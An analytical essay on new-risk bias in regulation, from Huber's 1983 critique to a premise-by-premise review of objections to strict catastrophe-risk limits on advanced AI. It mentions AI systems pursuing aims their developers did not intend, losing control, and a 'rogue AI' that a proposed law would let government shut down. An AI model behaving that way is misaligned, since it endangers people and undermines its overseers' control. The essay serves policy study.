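# New-risk bias and grandfathering as an objection to strict limits on AI risk

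## What it means to regulate a new hazard more strictly than an old one

A company that began building a coal-fired power plant in the United States in 1980 had to fit it with equipment to remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. A company already running a coal plant from the 1960s generally did not, because the federal standards under the Clean Air Act applied to old plants only after major changes. The rules differed because of the plants' age, even though a tonne of sulphur dioxide does the same damage from either one.

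Lawyers speak of grandfathering when a rule exempts what already exists and applies only to what comes later. Economists use the term "vintage-differentiated regulation" for the wider family of rules whose strictness depends on when a plant or product entered service. Since the early 1980s, critics have argued that such rules reflect a bias against new risks, and that this bias can cause deaths by protecting dangerous old plants and products from safer competitors. New-risk bias means holding a new hazard to a stricter standard than an old hazard of similar size without a good reason for the difference. Extra strictness because a hazard is new (a novelty premium) may be justified, in which case it is not a bias.

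Advanced AI is a new hazard, and some researchers want governments to hold the chance of an AI catastrophe to levels as low as those for airliners and nuclear reactors, or lower. Their proposal is open to the same complaint, and whether the complaint succeeds depends a lot on what "strict" means.

### The basic terms

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a regulator or a society will accept from an activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

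The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing. If nobody has tested whether a food colouring causes cancer, it can be sold where the agency must prove it unsafe, but not where the manufacturer must prove it safe.

This leads to two styles of regulation. Under screening, an applicant must show that a product is safe before getting permission to sell it, as a drug company must with a new medicine. Standard setting covers things already in use, and the agency must show that they are dangerous. The US workplace safety agency, for instance, must show that a chemical poses a significant risk before it can lower the exposure limit.

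The last term, "fat tail", comes from statistics and describes a distribution in which extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the expected loss. Deaths in war are an example, since the two world wars killed more people than all the other wars of the twentieth century combined. A long run of quiet years is poor evidence about such a hazard, because most of the expected harm comes from extreme years that have not happened yet.

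### Three meanings of "strict"

People call a rule strict when it tolerates less risk, when it puts a heavier burden of proof on the person who wants to go ahead, or when it lets the regulator step in earlier. A rule can do one of these without doing the others. A lower speed limit, for example, reduces the tolerated risk, but the police must still prove the offence and can do so only after the driver has committed it.

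The burden of proof can make regulation stricter for a new hazard than for an old one, even when the tolerated risk is the same. Suppose the limit for some kind of accident is one in 10,000 a year for both old and new machines, and the best evidence puts a new machine's risk somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The machine can't be sold if its maker must prove that it meets the limit, but it can be sold if the agency must prove that it exceeds the limit. The choice of who must prove the case matters more when the evidence is weaker, as it usually is for new things. A heavy burden on makers therefore restricts new things most, even where the legislature never meant to tolerate less risk from them.

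Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build this separation into a scheme for certifying AI systems. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, which they regard as a value judgement. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate by measuring how often it answers wrongly when given many slightly altered inputs. They demonstrate the scheme on an automatic braking system. But the tests cover only the system's own errors, not what a malicious user could do with it, so they would miss much of what people fear from the most capable models.

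The timing of intervention can also vary on its own. The EU's AI Act intervenes early without stating how much risk is tolerable. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (a count of arithmetic steps), whether or not the model has hurt anyone. A draft US federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has lobbied Congress to pass would allow the most drastic step only at a much later point. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model threatened at least $1 billion of damage to property. Those figures specify how severe the harm must be but not how probable.

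### Numbers for AI

A strict AI tolerance requires the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI to be at or below the levels set for the most tightly regulated industries. In an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell started from a tolerable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year and argued that the tolerable chance of human extinction must be lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He called current AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a present extinction risk of around one in 1,000 a year. The same article reports much larger guesses from the heads of AI companies, 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but those are not annual figures and they refer to catastrophic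 harm in general. In remarks to NDTV, Russell also urged governments to set a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, arrives at a different number. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI. The essay says that a well-run refinery will routinely accept a single source of risk expected to cause very roughly one death in 10,000 years, and that NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. For extinction, it uses the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly resolved to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. The engineer doubts that AI can meet this standard. The essay starts from surveyed experts' median estimate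 of 5 to 10 per cent, then very roughly credits an international ban on superintelligence with cutting the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge research effort with cutting it by another factor of 10. Even the most hopeful of these figures leave one chance in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit. For anyone who accepts these estimates, a limit this strict amounts to a prohibition, at least for now.

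A numerical limit on risk can be so lenient that it is hard to call it bias against new hazards, though. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts the methods of older dangerous industries for AI developers, gives an illustrative limit of 10 per cent per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Koessler and colleagues, who have written at length on how such limits would work, propose no number. They give only a template, in which the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They argue that the estimates are too unreliable for such a limit alone to determine whether a company may release a model. Past incidents are few, nobody understands well why the systems fail, and a company facing a hard limit has a strong incentive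 to produce a low estimate. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as giving real help with a biological weapon) at which a developer must add safeguards. If the estimates improve, they would give risk limits more weight.

### The comparison with aviation

The usual point of comparison is the US aviation rule, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This looks stricter than every limit above except the bottom of Russell's range, but much of the difference comes from the unit. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year at exactly that failure rate would have about one chance in 114,000 of such a failure, which is nearly three times Compton's limit and almost 900 times the upper end of Russell's range. Koessler and colleagues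 describe a similar problem with rocket launches. US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The number more than tripled, but the overall strictness hardly changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. Anyone comparing an AI tolerance with an older industry's has to establish what unit each uses and how many kinds of accident it covers before calling the difference biased.

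Some also doubt that the comparison makes sense. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop at the AI Action Summit where people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials. Participants pointed out that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents, and that their generality makes the risks hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also still new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the worry about novelty, but a weaker one to the worry about generality, because a reactor has a single purpose and can kill people in only a few ways.

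Regulators also set very low risk tolerances in older industries, so a low tolerance need not be a response to novelty. They commonly distinguish individual risk, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines as the annual probability of death of a single person, from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule for societal risk, cited by Koessler and colleagues, is deliberately stricter on large accidents. It permits an accident with 10 × *N* deaths a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup> per year. The limit is therefore one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for a thousand, which is 10,000 times lower for 100 times as many deaths. Extended to the whole human population, the formula would give a limit of about 10<sup>−23</sup> per year, which nobody could verify, so it does not scale that far. Still,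 a strict tolerance for AI risk could also be based on the size of the possible accident, and it would then not be a novelty premium.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. New systems therefore face the same limit as old ones, rather than a stricter one. The difficulty in applying this principle to AI is choosing the baseline. Some developers currently compare a new model with human performance, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

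### What the law contains in late 2026

None of the strict numbers is law. Levy and Perl found no numerical definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, China's rules or the main US framework, which is voluntary. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the figures in California's SB 53 define which outcomes count as catastrophic: death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damage. They don't limit the probability of such outcomes.

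In practice, developers write their own thresholds, because SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU Act both rely on safety frameworks that the companies draw up. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve of these documents and found none that expressed a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI specified a harm of more than one hundred deaths for misuse but gave no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

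The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not set a number for acceptable risk either. The bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, treats the risk from a model as acceptable when safeguards ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two equally dangerous models could therefore be treated differently if one had greater expected benefits. Critics of new-risk bias have always wanted roughly this kind of weighing of risks against benefits. Developers would again set their own risk thresholds, though licensed outside bodies would assess the largest companies.

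The objection to a strict limit on AI risk applies only to proposals, because existing laws do not set a level of tolerated risk. Critics of those laws may still have a case about timing or paperwork.

According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation, and developers must demonstrate that they meet it, whereas AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines how AI could move towards the older pattern. Developers would have to model their risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance that policymakers had set in advance before certifying a system for release. Even with a generous tolerance, such a scheme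 would put the burden of proof on the developer and involve the regulator early, so a critic who accepted the tolerance might still object to the certification requirement.

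## Peter Huber's critique of 1983 and its successors

Peter Huber, who had a doctorate in mechanical engineering, made the classic case against requiring permission in advance while he was clerking at the US Supreme Court. "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation" appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in September 1983, and a shorter magazine version, *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, followed in November 1983. Huber called agencies that set standards for known dangers "exorcists" and agencies that screen risks before allowing them "gatekeepers". He objected that Congress had assigned most old risks to the exorcists and most new ones to the gatekeepers, which were far harsher.

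Cars had to meet standards, for instance, while a new aircraft needed a licence. Single agencies also treated old and new risks differently. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screened new pesticides and mostly left the old ones alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screened new food additives but kept natural foods in a separate category, along with substances that scientists had considered familiar and harmless when the agency polled them in the late 1950s.

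### What screening does to a new product

Huber's main illustration was a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene, a solvent that causes cancer. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, wanted to stop assembling evidence chemical by chemical. It planned a policy under which employers could not introduce a chemical that caused cancer in test animals unless they proved that some level of exposure was safe. The Court rejected this approach and held that OSHA itself had a duty to show a significant risk.

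By contrast, when a company applies to sell a new food additive, the FDA can keep the additive off the market just by saying it doesn't know whether it's safe. Huber wrote that a screening agency "can survive a judicial challenge by proving its complete ignorance".

Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence. Huber imagined a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but needs $20 million of tests, so no company would ever submit it. He thought the expense also pushed companies towards products with large markets, such as pesticides that kill many kinds of insects, because they can spread the cost of one approval over more sales. Delay hurts the maker of a new drug, which earns nothing from it while the agency deliberates and the patent runs down. But the owner of an old factory benefits when an agency is slow to set a standard, because he saves the cost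 of compliance in the meantime, and legal challenges can prolong that delay, possibly for ever.

In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust in textile mills, under a law that required such limits to be "feasible". By OSHA's own estimate, 15 per cent of textile workers would still suffer from byssinosis, a lung disease, under the new limit, but anything stricter would have cost the industry too much. Huber found few such concessions to cost in screening laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, had no duty to consider the economic effects of withholding a licence. Where a law did tell a screening agency to weigh costs against benefits, the applicant usually had to prove the benefits, so any doubt about them again counted against the product.

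All this happens before the product has helped or hurt anyone, and Huber thought that such early judgements were likely to be bad. People who wanted to ban vaccination a century earlier could hardly have taken the eradication of smallpox into account. Risks are also easy to exaggerate when there are no deaths to count. Strict regulation can also lead the public to demand even stricter regulation, because people infer from it that the product must be dangerous.

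### Why legislatures do it

Huber's own explanation was political. Cleaning up an old hazard hurts identifiable people, such as factory owners who have to buy equipment and consumers who lose things they are used to, and they complain. Excluding a new product seems to harm nobody, because industry learns to stay out of the field and the people who would have benefited never find out what they missed. Even when a patient dies while a drug awaits approval, people seldom blame a congressman.

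Huber considered other explanations and found most of them unconvincing. One was that regulators know less about new hazards, but he answered that ignorance was pervasive even for hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. Another was that rare catastrophes frighten people more than common causes of death do, but he replied that old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. He found somewhat more convincing the economist Robert Crandall's account that old industrial regions use the rules against newer ones.

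Huber dismisses the first explanation too quickly. Scientists may not know everything about wood fires, but they have a long record of deaths to work from, and Huber's own complaint about early regulation was that new products have no such record. If there really is less evidence about new hazards, some of the extra caution could be a response to that rather than to politics. His political explanation may still account for why the caution goes as far as it does.

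### Substitutes and total risk

None of this would cost lives if new products simply added to the dangers that people already face. Keeping one out would then make life safer, if perhaps poorer. But Huber's central claim was that most new products replace something. Suppose that a new product would kill 20 people a year and the old product it would displace kills 50. A ban on the new one prevents 20 deaths and preserves 50, so it costs 30 lives a year on balance. The regulator who looks only at the new product will see the 20 and be satisfied. (The sum comes out differently if the new product also attracts people who never used the old one, because their risk is a pure addition.)

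The agencies generally could not make this calculation. The FDA could not lawfully approve a sweetener merely for being safer than saccharin. It banned plastic drink bottles made of acrylonitrile because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The FDA had no legal power to consider that exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic bottles arrived.

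As a remedy, Huber proposed putting all products that do the same job under one agency, which would compare their risks and apply roughly the same criteria to each. A single agency would cover every source of electric power, for instance. He thought it much easier to tell which of two things is more dangerous than to establish that one of them is safe. He also expected the scheme to work without a campaign against old hazards, since the ones nobody dared to touch would be the benchmark for judging new ones.

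Critics told Huber that risks such as cancer, sabotage and rare catastrophes were too different to compare and that each needed special treatment. He replied that an agency with finite resources would be unable to act if it had to respect all these distinctions, and that under a screening system that inaction leaves old risks in place and keeps new ones out.

Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, extended the substitution argument to more cases. Whipple, who managed energy studies at a research institute for the electricity industry, pointed out that sealing a house against draughts saves energy but traps radon, a radioactive gas. On the usual assumptions, cutting airflow by 20 per cent would cause about 200 more lung cancers per million people over a lifetime. He also cited a German-based estimate that making and installing $33 million worth of safety equipment leads to about one death,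 or the equivalent in lost working days, among the workers who do it. By that estimate, safety equipment that costs more than $33 million per life saved does more harm than good. This matters for any very low risk tolerance, whether the hazard is new or old, because the final reductions in risk tend to be expensive.

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the argument its best-known academic form in a 1990 article, *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State*. One of his paradoxes was that strict regulation of new risks can raise total risk by keeping older, more dangerous things in service. Another was that very strict laws can lead to too little regulation, because an agency that must impose ruinous limits on any substance it regulates will regulate very few.

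In *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996), Sunstein then widened the inquiry from new products to regulation in general. He distinguished the regulated risk, which the agency is trying to reduce, from ancillary risks, which its rule increases. For example, fuel economy standards may lead manufacturers to build smaller and more dangerous cars. A ban on a substance may lead people to use a worse substitute, or deprive them of a benefit the substance had.

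Sunstein did not want agencies to investigate every side effect, since they could then do nothing else. He thought an agency should decide whether to investigate one by weighing how much harm the delay would do, what the inquiry would cost and how likely it was to change the agency's decision. He admitted that this was circular, because an agency has to know something about a side effect before it can tell whether it is worth studying. His legal proposals were fairly modest. Courts should let agencies minimise total risk unless Congress had clearly forbidden it, and Congress should tell agencies to avoid, as far as feasible, creating greater risks than they remove.

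Sunstein also conceded a point that Huber had resisted, which is that ordinary people care about more than the expected number of deaths. They care whether a risk is voluntary, dreaded, potentially catastrophic or likely to fall on future generations, and whether it is new and poorly understood. Sunstein thought it "fully rational" for a democracy to weigh these concerns, provided that people accept the need for tradeoffs. On this view, a stricter standard for a new hazard doesn't prove bias, even if an old hazard causes just as many deaths. Newness is the weakest of these concerns, though, because a death from a new cause is no worse than a death from an old one. It is hard to see why newness should matter except as a sign that people understand the cause less well.

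### Counting the side benefits

Regulation has good side effects as well as bad ones. In 2002 Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, complained that scholars and judges who followed this line of argument, Sunstein among them, had counted only the bad ones. They argued that an analyst who looks for lives lost through regulation and never for extra lives saved will conclude that there is too much regulation, whatever the facts are.

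One of their examples was the US limit on carbon monoxide from car exhausts. It was meant to clean the air, which analysts expected to save between 212 and 551 lives a year, but it also made the fumes of an idling engine less deadly. Accidental deaths from car exhaust fell by half between about 1970 and 1987, although the growth in people and vehicles should have doubled them. Another example was a proposed carbon tax of $25 per metric ton. Economists who modelled it found that it would also reduce ordinary air pollution, a benefit worth $13 to $14 for each ton of carbon cut.

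John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who had done most to develop the analysis of risk tradeoffs, expected side harms to be more common than side benefits. They argued that well-organised groups lobby for rules that move a risk onto people who are absent from the discussion, and that nothing comparable produces side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz replied that a lobby has good reason to prefer a rule that also helps others, because those others may become allies. They added that the theory covers only risks that move from one group to another, which are a small part of the subject. Their reply seems right, but neither side counted the side harms and side benefits, so it shows only that nobody had established an imbalance, not that the benefits are as large as the harms.

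Rascoff and Revesz's criticism is strongest against the argument that regulation kills by making people poorer. In 1992 a White House office held up OSHA's proposed limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants. OSHA expected the limits to save between eight and thirteen lives a year. The office's acting head suggested that the lost income might kill more workers than that, because poorer people tend to die younger. The office backed down after an outcry in Congress. Rascoff and Revesz objected that illness also makes people poor, so the link between income and health does not show how many people a costly rule will kill. And if lost income shortens lives, the jobs a rule creates must lengthen them. The argument also doesn't depend on Huber's distinction between new and old risks, since it applies to every expensive rule, and OSHA was trying to control contaminants that were already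 in the workplace.

The substitution argument is harder to dismiss, because a product and its replacement are usually easy to identify. But it too depends on a full count of a rule's effects. The EPA expected a ban on asbestos to push industry to invent new materials. If strict rules sometimes lead companies to invent safer products, the old product still on the market today is the wrong baseline for judging those rules.

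### Whether the law was biased at all

In 1985 Huber extended his criticism to the courts. He divided hazards into private risks, such as cars and wood stoves, and public risks, such as vaccines, chemical additives and nuclear plants, which are mass-produced, widely spread and beyond the control of the people who bear them. He argued that judges and juries were so sympathetic to the victims of public risks that they drove useful new technologies off the market, and that they should defer to expert agencies. This recommendation is surprising, because he had attacked the agencies two years before, but it fits his hope for an agency that compares risks.

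Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, answered that Huber had looked only at the cases that reach a courtroom. They separated process bias, which affects how courts treat a claim, from access bias, which affects whether anyone brings it. For the sake of argument they granted that courts favour victims. But the harm from a public risk often appears decades later, in small amounts, among scattered people who can't prove which company caused it, and each would rather someone else paid for the lawsuit. Lawyers who work for a share of the award do not solve the problem. A lawyer who expects to spend $500,000 on a case and would get 25 per cent of any award will take it only if the expected award is more than $2 million. Producers will therefore never pay for many harms that are large in total. If so, courts that favour victims may only be making up for the cases that are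 never brought.

Gillette and Krier did not measure either bias, so they could not say that the two cancel out. They showed that harsh verdicts alone don't prove that the law as a whole is harsh. Their reply doesn't apply neatly to Huber's 1983 articles, because an agency that screens products doesn't wait for victims to sue, so its decisions aren't softened by the suits that victims never bring.

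Gillette and Krier's account of why companies neglect such risks is more damaging to Huber. A 1 per cent chance of a $100 million loss in twenty years is an expected loss of $1 million, but at an interest rate of 10 per cent that is worth only about $150,000 today, and the manager making the decision will probably have left by then. A company can also ignore any part of a loss that exceeds its assets, since it cannot pay more than it owns. Gillette and Krier were particularly worried about very unlikely, catastrophic and irreversible harms, where people cannot learn from trial and error in time. Huber had praised the old liability system because it acted only on proven harm and only once people knew what a product was good for. That is an advantage when the harm appears quickly and the company can pay for it. When the harm is delayed or too large for the company to pay for, screening may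 be the only point at which anyone has both the power and a reason to prevent it.

### Whether newer means safer

Huber's argument rests on his factual claim in the magazine article that new technologies, products and processes are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". By 1985 he had softened this to a rule of thumb that newer is "generally safer than older".

In the magazine, Huber supported his claim with examples and the observation that life was getting safer. Life was certainly getting safer. Whipple reported that US life expectancy at age 35 had risen by ten years between 1900 and 1983. But Whipple also said that nobody understood what had caused the gains, and life expectancy could have risen overall even if many new products were harmful. Many of the new products on the market in 1983 had also been through screening, which some of the worst candidates had presumably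 failed, so the good record of the products that passed is poor evidence of what would happen without screening.

The counterexamples are well known. In the 1950s a German company introduced thalidomide, which doctors prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects before its withdrawal in 1961. In the early 1970s a US safety agency made manufacturers treat children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called Tris, and about five years later people became concerned that children were absorbing a carcinogen through the skin. Whipple judged that the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 had probably done more harm than good. He sided with Huber and thought that regulators overlooked substitution far too often, but he wrote that no one knew how common harmful substitutions were. "Almost uniformly" was therefore a guess, and the evidence probably supports no more than "often".

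If new products were always safer than old ones, every refusal would be a mistake and it would be best to have no screening agency. If they are only often safer, whether admitting them all saves lives depends on how dangerous the exceptions are. Suppose ten old products each kill 100 people a year, and ten new ones could replace them. Nine of the new ones would kill 50 people each and the tenth would kill 1,000. Admitting them all would raise the total from 1,000 deaths a year to 1,450, even though nine of the ten are twice as safe as what they replace. Keeping out only the tenth would lower it to 550. If the tenth killed 300 people instead, admitting them all would result in 750 deaths, fewer than if they were all refused.

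Whether strict regulation increases deaths depends on what share of new products are safer, how much harm the worst of them could do, and how well screening identifies those. Huber wrote as if the share alone were enough. That may be nearly true for sweeteners and bottles, since even a bad one is unlikely to be hundreds of times worse than its rival. But when a hazard is fat-tailed, the harm from a rare bad product can exceed the benefits of all the good ones combined.

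His proposal to compare substitutes does not depend on the strong claim. An agency that compares an old product with a new one can favor whichever is safer. But it would still need evidence about both, and only the old product has decades of accidents and illnesses to study. Merging the agencies would not settle who has to supply the missing evidence about the new one.

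## The objection to strict AI tolerance, premise by premise

Huber wrote about pesticides, food additives and power plants, but the same complaint fits a demand that advanced AI carry almost no chance of catastrophe. As an argument, it runs:

1. Regulators hold new hazards to stricter standards than old hazards of similar size.
2. This does harm, because it keeps older and worse hazards in use.
3. Newness alone is no good reason for the difference.
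4. A strict AI tolerance is a case of the same practice.

Therefore regulators should hold AI to the tolerance that they apply to familiar hazards.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument about AI. This section reconstructs it from the work of different writers, most of whom were writing about something narrower than catastrophe. Some say that special limits on AI are unfair, some that they lead to deaths, and some that the demand for them comes from fear of the unfamiliar. These complaints depend on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

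### Treating like risks alike

The fairness version of the objection is that regulators should treat similar risks alike. It depends on premises 1, 3 and 4 but not premise 2, since an arbitrary difference in treatment would be unfair even if it caused no deaths.

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, made this complaint about a Colorado law that put special duties on anyone using AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argued that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Dickinson, who would leave nearly all of AI's harms to the general law of injury, contract and crime, writes in *Law Proofing the Future*, "Harm is still harm". The law professor Orly Lobel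 complains that people judge AI's failures in absolute terms instead of comparing them with the failures of the humans it would replace. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) calls the result "a double standard and a strong bias toward human action".

All three have a familiar counterpart. A court can compare a biased algorithm with a biased manager, and a hospital can compare the tumours a program misses with those a radiologist misses. It is much harder to name a familiar hazard that resembles an AI catastrophe, and without one the fairness version has nothing to compare it with. Dickinson's remedy also works mainly after the damage, so it is of little use if the damage is more than any company could pay for.

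In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker extends the fairness argument to extinction risk. Decker points out that people who drive to work may run somebody over, and people who play outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity, and concludes that "risking the death of others cannot itself be the end of the argument". That is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is always wrong to impose a risk of death on others. It doesn't help much against a numerical limit, because the limit already allows some risk and the dispute is about how much.

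Arkoudas states premise 3 most plainly in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, writing that "neither novelty nor scope by themselves are compelling arguments for stringent regulation". If some friends use a blockchain to track the books they lend each other, the technology is new but nobody needs to regulate it. Money laundering needs regulating whether the criminals use cryptocurrency or cash. Arkoudas would leave AI in aircraft to the aviation regulator and AI in reactors to the nuclear regulator, as already happens with ordinary software. He adds that ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI. That comparison, from 2024, is weak evidence about catastrophe, since a fat-tailed hazard can look harmless for years.

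Premise 3 is hard to dispute, but it covers only newness "alone", and a new technology may also be poorly understood or fall into a gap between existing laws. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, criticises lawyers who treat AI as exceptional, partly because they credit today's systems with the powers of hypothetical ones. Yet he grants that asking what is exceptional about a technology can expose gaps in the law, which he would fill with narrow measures such as documentation duties. Newness would then be a reason to look for problems that could justify a rule, but would not justify one by itself.

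### Which standard should move

Even if an inconsistency is proven, a regulator still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose an old gas store and a new one stand outside the same town, and an explosion at either would kill 100 people. The law allows the old store a one in 10,000 chance of exploding each year and the new one a one in a million chance. The expected toll is then one death per century from the old store and one per 10,000 years from the new one.

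The regulator could make the limits consistent by relaxing the new store's limit to match the old one's, or by tightening the old store's limit to match the new one's. The town could expect two deaths a century in the first case and two deaths in 10,000 years in the second. The regulator could also show that the cases differ. Perhaps strengthening the old store would cost $1 billion, while the designers of the new one can add a second valve for $50,000. A regulator that required the same spending per life saved would then set unequal limits on purpose. Premise 2 doesn't settle the choice either. If the strict limit stops the new store from replacing the old one, the regulator has a reason to relax it, but could also order the old store to close.

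People often use consistency to argue for stricter limits on AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing similar odds for its next generation of aircraft. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, AI is a new hazard that currently gets far more lenient treatment than old ones, which is the reverse of premise 1.

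The nuclear comparison can backfire, though. An online parody, meant to show how thin AI companies' safety policies are, rewrote one as the policy of a nuclear operator that admitted it did not yet know how to run its plant safely. One reader replied that regulators had been far too hard on nuclear power, so the imaginary operator's call for a balanced approach sounded sensible. The same reader was very worried about AI, because weighing harms against benefits looks quite different when the harms may include extinction. Someone can think that society overreacted to nuclear reactors and still want a strict limit on AI, provided that the limit is justified by the size of the possible loss.

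*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* already requires developers to justify and document any significant departure from the risk tolerances of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. This applies to lenient limits as well as strict ones. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety frameworks on this point and gave at least one a zero, finding no sign that the company had compared its approach with established norms.

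Older industries have no common standard of risk tolerance that a developer could apply to AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach". US regulators consider how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients will use the device. Even the British nuclear regulator has two limits, which differ by a factor of 100, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The argument's conclusion that AI should face "the tolerance applied to familiar hazards" therefore doesn't specify which hazard or which limit to use.

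### Lives lost while waiting

The consequences version does support looser limits, because its objection is that strict limits cause deaths. A critic who infers this from the history of drugs or nuclear power needs premises 1, 2 and 4. A critic who directly estimates the harm from delaying AI needs only premise 2 as applied to AI, whether or not regulators treated other new technologies the same way.

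The milder claims concern AI tools that do a job better than people. Lyons warns that strict rules may end up "locking in flawed human systems", since a company can test and correct an algorithm in ways it can't with a manager. Lobel, in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), gives the example of medical diagnosis, where AI has outperformed doctors on various tasks but faces regulatory hurdles.

AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) uses a historical case close to grandfathering as a warning. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag, which limited the vehicle to walking pace. Horse-drawn carriages kept their right to go fast, even though horses, unlike engines, can bolt. The article says that after Parliament repealed the rule in 1896, more people were hurt because they had never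 learned to get out of the way of fast vehicles, but it gives no casualty figures. It ends by advising officials not to regulate generative AI by analogy with earlier technology because the two are so different, advice that is in tension with the objection.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about extinction, makes a far more ambitious argument. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. In Huber's terms, ordinary mortality is the older and worse hazard.

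Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would fall to one in three.

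This model compares launching now with never launching, whereas a strict tolerance usually means waiting until the risk is low enough. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting, and the best delay in them is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Rough arithmetic shows why. About 62 million people now die each year. If waiting a year removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody, it would save about 8 million lives on average. The wait would lose far more lives than it saved if superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million deaths, but slightly fewer if it would have prevented only a tenth of them, or about 6 million.

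The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 work, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future generations count. For a reader who cares about those generations, the same reasoning can support a strict tolerance.

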